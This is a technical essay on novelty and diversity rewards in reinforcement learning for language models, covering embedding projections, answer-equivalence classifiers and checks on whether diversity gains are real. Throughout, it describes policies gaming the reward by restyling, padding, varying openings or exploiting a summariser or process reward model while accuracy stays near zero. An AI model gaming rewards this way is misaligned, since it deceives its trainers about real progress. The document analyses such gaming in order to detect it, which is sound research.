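Suppose an embedding has three dimensions, the first for content and the other two for style. Two responses with the same content and different styles have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both have length one.

| Dimensions kept | First response | Second response | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
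| Content only | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Style only | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6) | 0 | 1 |

The full distance of 0.36 is a blend of the other two. For any pair of responses that divide their length between content and style in this way,

distance = 0.64 · (content distance) + 0.36 · (style distance)

The weights are 0.8² = 0.64 for content and 0.6² = 0.36 for style. A policy that changes its style completely but keeps its content therefore gets a reward of 0.36, while one that keeps its style and moves a moderate 0.3 in content gets 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.19.

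Real embeddings have no axes labelled "content" or "style". The two may also overlap, since writing about a tender subject tends to have a tender voice. Separating them requires estimating which directions encode one of the two and removing those directions.

### Projecting out a subspace

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2024) describes a novelty reward for style. A generator writes several texts in a row for one stated goal, and each text is rewarded for differing from the earlier ones. The goals already varied from prompt to prompt, and a plain embedding distance would also reflect the goal, so the researchers removed the goal from the embeddings and compared what was left.

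The computation has three steps:

1. The trainer embeds all the goals in the batch and applies a QR decomposition, a standard routine that turns a set of vectors into perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions. These become the columns of a matrix Q.
2. It builds the projection matrix P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the goal directions. Since the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, QᵀQ is the identity matrix and P is simply QQᵀ.
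3. It subtracts that part from each text's embedding φ(x), written as a row: style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P.

The reward is one minus the highest similarity to any earlier text in the sequence:

reward = 1 − max cos(style(x), style(x′))

Because the range of similarities changes with the number of earlier texts, the trainer also normalises for the length of the sequence. It then multiplies the result by the other parts of the reward, including a length penalty. Beutel and colleagues added this penalty because the generator could easily raise its diversity by inserting arbitrary text.

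In the three-dimensional example, one goal with the embedding (1, 0, 0) gives a P that keeps only the first coordinate. Subtracting the projection from each embedding leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), as shown in the last row of the table.

The method treats everything outside the goal directions as style, which is only roughly true because a goal is itself a sentence written in some style. If the batch contains a second goal at (0.8, 0.6, 0), the two goals together span the first two dimensions, so the subtraction leaves nothing of the first response, and its similarity to other texts is undefined. Real remainders will seldom be exactly zero, but the direction of a very small one depends mostly on noise, and cosine similarity gives it the same weight as a large one. Each goal that isn't a combination of the others removes a dimension, so with an embedder that outputs 384 numbers, 384 such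 goals would remove everything.

An ordinary novelty reward could use the prompt in place of the goal. Projecting the prompt out of the answer embeddings would spread apart answers that cluster around it. For example, two answers that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the prompt, and whose remainders are orthogonal, would go from a cosine distance of 0.19 to 1. However, the remainders contain both content and style, so the reward would increase as much for restyling as for new ideas.

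### Removing style instead

To reward content, a designer needs the opposite projection, one that removes style. This is harder to build because the goals in OpenAI's system were already written down, while nobody has a list of sentences that represent style alone. The designer has to find the style directions by comparing texts, such as many texts in two or more known styles, each labeled with its style.

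Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest change to a set of embeddings that stops every linear classifier from detecting a label. For embeddings X and labels C, the projection is

P = I − W⁺(WΣ)(WΣ)⁺W

Here Σ is the covariance between embeddings and labels, W rescales the embeddings so that they spread equally in all directions, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. The method evens out the spread of the embeddings, removes the directions in which they vary with the label, and then restores the original scale. If the spread is already even and there are only two styles, it removes the difference between the two styles' average embeddings.

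For the example responses, that difference is (0, 0.6, −0.6). Removing this direction turns both embeddings into (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), so their distance is zero and restyling gets no novelty reward. The content coordinate is unchanged.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on ten embedders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2. In their motivating example, US senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills cluster by source more than by subject. They grouped bill summaries and newspaper articles into 21 clusters and measured purity, the extent to which each cluster holds a single policy topic. Erasing source information from the embeddings raised purity from 0.346 to 0.507 for MiniLM and from 0.365 to 0.504 for mpnet. Applying projections fitted on one collection to MiniLM and E5 embeddings of other texts did not lower scores on standard retrieval and similarity tests.

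Language was harder to erase from MiniLM, an English embedder. After the projection, the German or Italian translation ranked first in only 2.3% of MiniLM searches, whereas the rate for the large multilingual E5 model rose from 17.5% to 82.6%. For a novelty reward on MiniLM, checking the language directly is safer. The script check that Zhang and colleagues use takes almost no computation, but it works only for languages with different alphabets, so telling French from English requires a language classifier.

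Labels are the main obstacle. When Fan and colleagues erased the outlet from a set of news articles, retrieval didn't improve, because there were dozens of outlets and many had only a handful of articles. Replacing the labels with automatically generated features brought no measurable gain either. Fan and colleagues also point out that the projection can distort the remaining content if content and label are correlated. For instance, if the policy writes all its cautious advice in a formal tone, removing formality also removes some of the caution.

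All of these tests used fixed texts, but a policy in training could move to a style that nobody labelled. Suppose it writes a response in a third style, with the embedding (0.8, −0.6, 0). The same projection maps this to (0.8, −0.3, −0.3), at a distance of 0.44 from each of the first two responses, although all three have the same content.

To try this, a designer could have a language model rewrite a few hundred of the untrained policy's responses into the same fixed set of styles, use the style as the label, and fit the projection to the results. The designer would then need to check that rewrites of the same response move closer together and that responses with different content stay apart. Refitting the projection on recent samples during training would catch new styles. If a memory stores the original embeddings rather than the projected ones, the trainer can apply each new projection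 to both old and new responses.

### Rewriting responses before embedding

Another approach keeps the same embedder but changes the text it encodes. A second language model first reduces each response to a common form, such as one plain sentence that gives the recommendation. In the three-dimensional picture, both responses would then have embeddings close to (1, 0, 0).

Simple versions of this already exist. MoDA removes the reasoning trace and embeds only the final answer. *SD-E²* embeds each strategy separately. Stripping markup or a stock opening line from a response takes even less compute, since it needs no model. Judging from how the method works, not from experiments, a full rewrite should also deal with tone and persona, and a summary would probably drop padding too.

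The instruction to the rewriting model determines what counts as content. If a policy recommends Tokyo every time with a different reason and the summary keeps only the city, every distance is zero and the policy must name another city to earn any reward. If the summary also keeps the reason, the policy can still earn reward by varying it. A designer has to choose what the summary keeps for each kind of task, a choice that a general embedding distance hides.

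The rewriting model may itself have little variety and turn two different arguments into the same bland sentence, so that real novelty earns no reward. It may also phrase one idea in two ways, which puts back the variation it was supposed to remove. Always choosing the most probable next word would reduce this second problem but not eliminate it. Summaries are also short, which makes their embeddings less stable. A policy might also learn to exploit the summariser, for instance by mentioning a second option in passing so that it appears in the summary.

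The method takes far more computation than a projection. A batch like the one Hu and colleagues used, with 512 prompts and six responses each, would need 3,072 rewrites per training step, each generated token by token.

### A learned test for the same answer

The Meta paper replaces distance with a classifier that decides whether two responses are equivalent. Its method is called DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. For each response, the trainer counts the responses in the group that the classifier judges different, and divides by the number of other responses:

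diversity_i = (number of responses judged different from i) / (n − 1)

The paper's example is a group of four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke scores 2/3 because it differs from two of the other three responses. The remaining two jokes each score 1 because they differ from all the others. The trainer multiplies this score by the quality reward. Rewriting a bug joke in another tone should earn no extra reward if the classifier ignores tone.

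The method therefore depends heavily on the classifier's training data. For general prompts, Li and colleagues at Meta used NoveltyBench's human annotations, which label whether pairs of model responses are equivalent. They trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs and held out 100. It matched the annotators' judgments on 78% of the held-out pairs, about the same as NoveltyBench's own classifier, and it accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for NoveltyBench's. GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the annotators less often.

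For the mathematics labels, eight models wrote solutions and Llama-3.3-70B judged whether two solutions used different strategies. The researchers then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter embedding model on those judgements. It reached 89% accuracy on 200 examples, measured against Llama's judgements rather than mathematicians'.

A classifier with 78% accuracy gives a usable but weaker signal. If it is wrong on 22% of pairs of either kind and its errors are independent, then in a group of eight, a response equivalent to all the others scores 0.22 on average instead of 0, and one that differs from all the others scores 0.78 instead of 1. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because if the classifier tends to classify a change in tone as a new answer, the policy can exploit that just as it would with an embedder.

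The paper compares DARLING with the reward for new four-word sequences, but not with embedding distance. The table gives the average number of different responses per prompt on NoveltyBench for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The untrained model averaged 5.28.

| Diversity reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 2.28 |
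| New four-word sequences | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Learned classifier | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Removing the division made a bigger difference to DARLING (2.14) than replacing word sequences with the classifier, which made a difference of 1.90 without the division and 0.56 with it. The researchers attribute this to noise in the reward, which the division magnifies. The metric also favours DARLING, because the classifier that counts different responses on NoveltyBench was trained on the same human annotations as the classifier in the reward.

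The competition mathematics results don't have this weakness, since answers are checked against a key. Averaged over four contests, DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 23.4% with plain GRPO to 26.9%, and the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right from 53.4% to 61.0%. The four-word reward reached 22.5% and 54.5% on the same two measures.

*Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest to comparing a learned test with embedding distance. It trained DARLING on two different sets of prompts, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as MoDA. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.419 for MoDA and 0.312 and 0.229 for the two DARLING models, which is unsurprising because MoDA's reward is an embedding distance. On the entailment classifier, MoDA scored 0.482 and the DARLING models 0.477 and 0.439, so MoDA's lead over one of them nearly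 disappeared. The methods also differ in their roles, gates and penalties, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of replacing distance with a learned test.

DARLING's published samples show another weakness, which is that the policy can vary its explanation and keep the same answer. A user asks for one website for buying a leather wallet and says that the reasoning isn't needed. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, the four answers name three shops, one of them twice, and each includes several lines of justification that the user had declined. Asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the trained model gives 53 in two of four answers, each time with a different account of how random the choice was. Li and colleagues regard a repeated shop with a new rationale as meaningfully distinct. This may follow from their definition. When they had language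 models judge distinctness, they asked whether the second response would give a reader substantially new information, and a new explanation does.

The classifier also takes more computation. The general version processes responses in pairs, so eight responses need 28 runs instead of eight, and a long memory of past responses would be impractical. The judgements can also conflict. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, the three can't be grouped consistently. And a yes-or-no verdict, like a bare similarity threshold, gives the same credit to a slightly different answer as to a completely different one.

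### When a new style is the novelty wanted

In fiction, removing style may remove much of what a reader values. Two stories with the same plot, one a comic monologue and the other a series of letters, are different stories. The separation of content from style then becomes a way to set the balance:

novelty = a · (content distance) + b · (style distance)

With a plain embedding distance, the weights in the three-dimensional example are fixed at 0.64 and 0.36, whether or not they suit the task. With separate distances, a designer could choose b = 0 for medical advice and equal weights for short stories. A style embedder, like those Jo and Raghavan used, could supply the second distance without any projection.

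Some systems aim to reward new wording but not new meaning. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to paraphrase questions. A language model first judges whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and those that don't receive no reward. The rest earn a diversity reward based on their overlap in word sequences and the similarity of their embeddings. Their embeddings should differ only because of wording or changes in meaning that the judge missed, and the embedding term rewards both. A paraphrase that subtly changes the question is likely to lie farther from the others than a faithful one, so the reward encourages the policy to produce paraphrases that the judge wrongly accepts.

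*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* has a similar setup for its rewrites of expert solutions. It describes the reward as encouraging each valid rewrite to add new semantic content, but the rewrites are all solutions to the same problem, and the reward's stated purpose is to stop them from following one template. A lexical measure, or an embedding with the content directions removed, would fit that purpose better.

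Even where style matters, a policy can vary it superficially, for example with exclamation marks, headings or a stock character voice. These would increase a style distance without improving the prose, and a quality reward can restrain them only if it responds to the quality of the prose. DARLING provides some evidence on this. On a creative-writing benchmark in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares stories, the 8-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 659 with plain GRPO to 905 with DARLING, and its clearest wins were for originality and avoiding cliché. The judge is a language model that played no part in the training reward, so the result suggests that the gains weren't only superficial, but it doesn't show that human readers would prefer the stories.

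## Checking whether the gain in novelty is real

Restyling or padding answers raises embedding distance, so a larger distance after training doesn't show that the policy now gives more distinct answers. Five checks can help. Rescoring the responses with another embedder comes first because it takes only minutes. Rephrasing the responses shows how much of the gain comes from style, and removing parts of them shows which parts the gain comes from. Counting distinct answers and using human raters come last, because counting requires a definition of "distinct" for each task and raters cost the most.

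Every check compares the trained policy with its starting model, and ideally also with a policy trained on quality alone. The prompts, number of responses and sampling temperature must match. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 increased the mean distance between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's stories from 0.125 to 0.138 before any training. The paper's distances are half the ordinary cosine distance. Length also matters, because reinforcement learning tended to shorten the stories, which can change the scores by itself. The researchers therefore added a length penalty, and the trained model's stories averaged 484 words, compared with 481 before training. Under a different penalty, they averaged 366.

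### Rescore with another embedder

A policy trained on one embedder's distances may learn changes that move that embedder's vectors but barely affect any other's. To test for this, the designer recomputes the mean distance with at least one embedder not used in the reward. A gain that is large on the reward's embedder but close to zero on the others suggests that the outputs have not become more novel.

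*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) samples 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and reports their mean distance under two embedders side by side, a large Sentence-BERT model and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Its training method gives the policy a bonus for spreading its probability over more responses and uses no embedder, so the policy could not have learned to exploit either one. A paper on a novelty reward would need a third column for the embedder used in the reward. Slocum et al.'s averages include each response's zero distance to itself, which makes them 15/16 of the ordinary pairwise mean, so they can't be compared directly with other papers' figures.

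The closest published case of the full test is in the short-story paper. DQO, the determinant method of Chen and colleagues, computes its reward with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The short-story researchers used DQO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own prompts, then measured the result with a different embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2. The mean distance rose from 0.125 to 0.135. Raising the untrained model's temperature to between 1.1 and 1.2 gives about the same gain. A version of DQO built on GRPO scored 0.118, slightly below the untrained model.

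This is a weak result for DQO. The policy may have moved its responses apart on MiniLM in ways that mpnet doesn't capture, or the diversity term may have been too weak to change much on any embedder. The MiniLM distance for the same stories would show which explanation is right. The researchers also used a larger model and smaller batches than Chen and colleagues, so their run may understate what DQO can do.

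A gain that carries over to a second general-purpose embedder is only mildly reassuring, because such embedders share most of their errors. If the gain is much larger under a style embedder, rephrasing is the next thing to check.

Some designers check the gain by having a language model rate diversity. Slocum and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate sets of four responses from 1 to 5 for variety of content, form and perspective, and found that it often rated low-quality text as less diverse. As they raised the temperature, embedding distance rose steadily, but the content rating fell again at the highest settings, where responses were close to nonsense. A low rating can therefore mean that the responses repeat each other or that they are bad, and a separate quality rating helps to tell which.

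### Rephrase every response and rescore

If a policy has only learned to vary its style, rewriting all its responses in one plain style should remove most of the gain. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind that did not involve embedding distance. They tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

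They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using the process reward model's score as the only reward. The score climbed above 0.8 during training, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. They then tested the policy on the held-out 2025 AIME.

| Solutions to the 2025 AIME problems | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
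| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the novelty score by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style, because the rephrased solutions kept the same mathematics.

That conclusion depends on the quality of the rephrasing. When Tiwari and colleagues built their set of rephrased solutions, they had GPT-4o check that each one kept the same operations, results and line of reasoning, and they discarded those that failed. They also inspected by hand any pair whose score had moved by more than 0.5. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average, so rephrasing alone doesn't have much effect. However, that control used a larger process reward model than the training experiment did, and the comparison above doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, so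 the 43% is a reasonable estimate rather than an exact share.

The other 57% survived rephrasing, but it wasn't evidence of good reasoning either, since nearly all the answers were wrong. Similarly, an embedding distance that survives rephrasing may come from padding, because a faithful rewrite keeps the irrelevant text.

The test needs three changes to work for embedding distance:

- **Every response has to be rewritten.** A process reward model scores each solution alone, but a distance depends on both members of a pair, so one response left in its original style would stay far from all the others.
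- **The rewrites need a common style.** Free rephrasing can introduce new variety in wording, which would add distance of its own.
- **The starting model's responses need the same treatment.** The rewriting model has its own habits of phrasing, which pull all texts closer together.

The starting model's responses need to be rewritten too, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose training raises the mean distance between responses from 0.12 to 0.24, and rewriting the trained policy's responses brings it back down to 0.12. Compared with the starting model's original 0.12, the whole gain seems to have been style. But if rewriting also reduces the starting model's distance from 0.12 to 0.08, the trained policy's rewritten responses are still 50% farther apart than the starting model's, so a good part of the gain was in content. If the two rewritten distances were nearly equal, that would suggest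 the gain was mostly style.

When rewriting is used only as a check, it is done once instead of at every training step. Checking two policies on 100 prompts, with ten responses per prompt, takes 2,000 rewrites. The policy also never trains against the rewriting model, so it cannot learn to exploit that model.

### Remove the parts that are easiest to vary

Some parts of a response, such as the opening phrase, the headings and a closing offer of help, can change with almost no loss of quality. Cutting them from every response and recomputing the distance shows whether the gain in novelty came mostly from them.

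Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested the effect of changing a solution's first token. In mathematical solutions this is usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", and models strongly favour a few of them. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model's most likely first token had an average probability of 0.65, and its twentieth most likely had about 0.00001. Yet the model solved 85.4% of the problems when forced to start with the twentieth, compared with 87.7% when it started with the most likely.

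One study tested whether a different first token leads to a different solution or only to a different first word. Researchers sampled solutions in four ways, removed the first token from each, and measured the semantic diversity of the rest using all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings. Solutions varied most when the first token was chosen with equal probability from the 20 most likely. Always starting with the twentieth most likely token also gave more variety than ordinary sampling, even though every solution then began with the same kind of unlikely opening.

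Their method has no novelty reward and varies the first token deliberately, so they knew what to remove. A designer checking an embedding reward has to work out what the policy learned to vary, and removing one token is almost certainly not enough. In the toy model of padding, suppose two 150-token responses have the same answer and unrelated openings, and the embedder averages over the text. One-token openings put the responses about 0.00004 apart, while 30-token openings put them 0.06 apart, which is more than half the usual distance between an assistant's answers to one prompt.

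A sensible check is to remove whole units from the responses and recompute the distance, starting with the first sentence, then the last, then all markup. Reading 20 or 30 responses from the trained policy will usually suggest other units to remove. If removing the first sentence brings the distance back to its level before training, the policy has learned to vary its opening sentence.

A gain in novelty that remains after the openings are removed isn't necessarily a gain in content, because an opening shapes the text that follows. A solution that starts with "Convert" will phrase its first steps differently from one that starts with "Let", even if both do the same calculation. Kim and No's other results are stronger evidence that the extra variety was useful. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, the share of problems solved on one attempt rose from 84.5% to 86.3%, and as training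 went on, fewer groups of solutions contained no correct one.

### Count the different answers

The next check is to sort the responses to each prompt into equivalence classes and count the classes. For short answers, this can be as simple as listing the cities a model recommends. Longer answers require a classifier, like the one in DARLING, or a fixed set of labels. The gain fails this check if the embedding distance rises while the number of classes stays flat or falls.

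The short-story paper includes a direct test of an embedding reward by this standard. Its method, DIVLM, continues pretraining a model on fiction, then applies GRPO with a reward for variety in the labels, such as genre and tone, that a language model assigns. The researchers also trained a version with mean cosine distance in place of the label reward. The table gives the average number of different labels among ten stories for the same prompt, calculated from the paper's coverage scores. The possible labels are nine genres, three tones (humorous, somber and neutral) and three styles (mainly description, action or dialogue).

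| Llama model | Mean distance | Genres | Tones | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.125 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| After extra pretraining on fiction | 0.174 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Pretraining, then the distance reward | 0.230 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Pretraining, then the label reward | 0.226 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The distance reward increased the mean distance by about a third over the model it started from. The number of genres also rose, so part of the gain was real. But the variety of tone and style fell back to the untrained model's level, losing what the extra pretraining had added. On distance alone, this model scored slightly higher than the one trained on labels, which had more variety on every count.

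This policy also raised its embedding distance while its stories became more alike in tone and in their balance of description, action and dialogue, so an embedding reward doesn't always lead to superficial restyling. The kind of variety it produces may depend on the task and the embedder.

Labels have their own errors. On 100 stories, the judge agreed with human annotators on genre 83% of the time, on tone 82% and on style 92%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Labels are also coarse, since ten somber fantasy stories can have ten different plots. The comparison also favors the label-trained model, because its reward included the labels. That advantage doesn't affect the fall in tone and style under the distance reward.

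Where answers can be checked against a key, a designer can measure how often at least one of several attempts is right. This rate should rise if the attempts use new approaches and stay the same if only the wording is new. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, GRPO-likelihood, which rewards unlikely answers, raised the share of unique four-word sequences on GSM8K from 0.32 to 0.86, but at least one of ten attempts was right on only 80.4% of problems, compared with 87.9% under plain GRPO. The rate also depends on the accuracy of single attempts, so the designer should report both.

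### Ask people

Human raters can notice kinds of sameness that no embedder, label or answer key covers, but their judgments are slow to collect. In the short-story paper's human study, three people rated each of 90 sets of five stories. At 480 words per story and ten minutes per set, that is 45 hours of reading.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the diversity of their models' responses, and it strongly favoured DQO over training on quality alone. In a small human study, the judge's evaluations were consistent with people's. This supports the claim that DQO's responses looked more varied to readers, but it validates the judge, not the embedding distance. A small study is also unlikely to show where the judge and people disagree, such as on the low-quality text that Slocum and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini marked down.

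The human study in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* compares three methods that use embeddings differently. Diversified Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), Chung and colleagues' offline method, weights preference pairs by embedding distance. The other two are DQO and DIVLM with its label reward. The study covered 30 prompts, and raters scored each set of five stories from 1 to 5 for quality and for diversity.

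| Method | Quality, people | Diversity, people | Diversity reward from labels | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| DIVLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

The two automatic scores, which come from a larger test with 100 prompts and ten stories per prompt, place DDPO much closer to DIVLM than people do. On the human scale, DDPO lies 12% of the way from DQO to DIVLM. On the label reward it lies 79% of the way, and on embedding distance it is ahead of DIVLM. If people's ratings are the standard, the label reward ranks all three methods correctly, but embedding distance reverses the top two.

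The likely reason is that DDPO's stories were poor. Only 1.7% of them passed the test for a complete story, with a beginning, a development and an ending. The researchers suggest that raters are reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse, even when the stories differ, and conclude that automatic measures of diversity may need to take quality into account. To avoid this problem, Tevet and Berant told raters to ignore quality. That instruction is appropriate for testing whether the embedder measures variety correctly, but not for deciding whether to release the model, because users don't benefit from a variety of unfinished stories.

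The evidence against cosine distance is weak because it depends on how just two of the three methods rank against each other. The label reward also had an advantage, since DIVLM was trained on it and was bound to score well on it. The gap between DQO and DDPO in the human ratings, 0.13 on a five-point scale, is small enough to be chance. A better test of the embedding reward would have shown raters stories from the model trained on cosine distance instead of labels, because that model differs from DIVLM only in its diversity reward.

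A designer with a small budget could show raters two sets of outputs for each prompt, one from the model trained with the novelty reward and one from the model trained on quality alone, without saying which is which. Raters would choose the more varied set and, separately, the better one. The worst outcome would be a large gain in embedding distance while raters choose between the sets no better than chance.

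### Reading an invented model card

A model card is a summary that developers publish with a model. The one below and all its numbers are invented. It describes an assistant trained with a novelty reward based on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and its headline claim is that the assistant is now "twice as diverse".

| 100 advice prompts, ten responses each | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding distance (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) | 0.12 | 0.24 |
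| Distinct recommendations per prompt | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Quality score out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

The distance is computed with the same embedder as the reward, so some increase was expected whatever the policy learned. The stable quality score makes garbled text unlikely but gives little information about style.

The flat count is a warning, but it doesn't prove that nothing improved, because the policy might give the same three recommendations more evenly. Suppose that, before training, six of ten responses gave one recommendation, three gave another and one gave the last. If two responses were 0.03 apart when they gave the same recommendation and 0.18 apart when they gave different ones, the mean would be the 0.12 reported. The most even split, four, three and three, would raise the mean only to 0.14, so a more even split can't explain a doubling.

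The rest of the increase has to come from larger distances between responses, and two quite different changes fit the card equally well:

| Change | Same recommendation | Different recommendations | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Restyling moves every pair apart | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| The three recommendations become less alike | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

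In the last row, the policy may have gone from suggesting three index funds to suggesting a fund, a house and a training course. That would be a real gain, but the count would not reflect it.

The company could separate the two cases by publishing the mean distance between responses that make the same recommendation. If that distance rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and rewriting all the responses in one plain style brought it back to about 0.03, the policy learned to present the same advice in more ways. Without those figures, the card shows only that the responses are farther apart on MiniLM, and a user who asks ten times still gets three recommendations.
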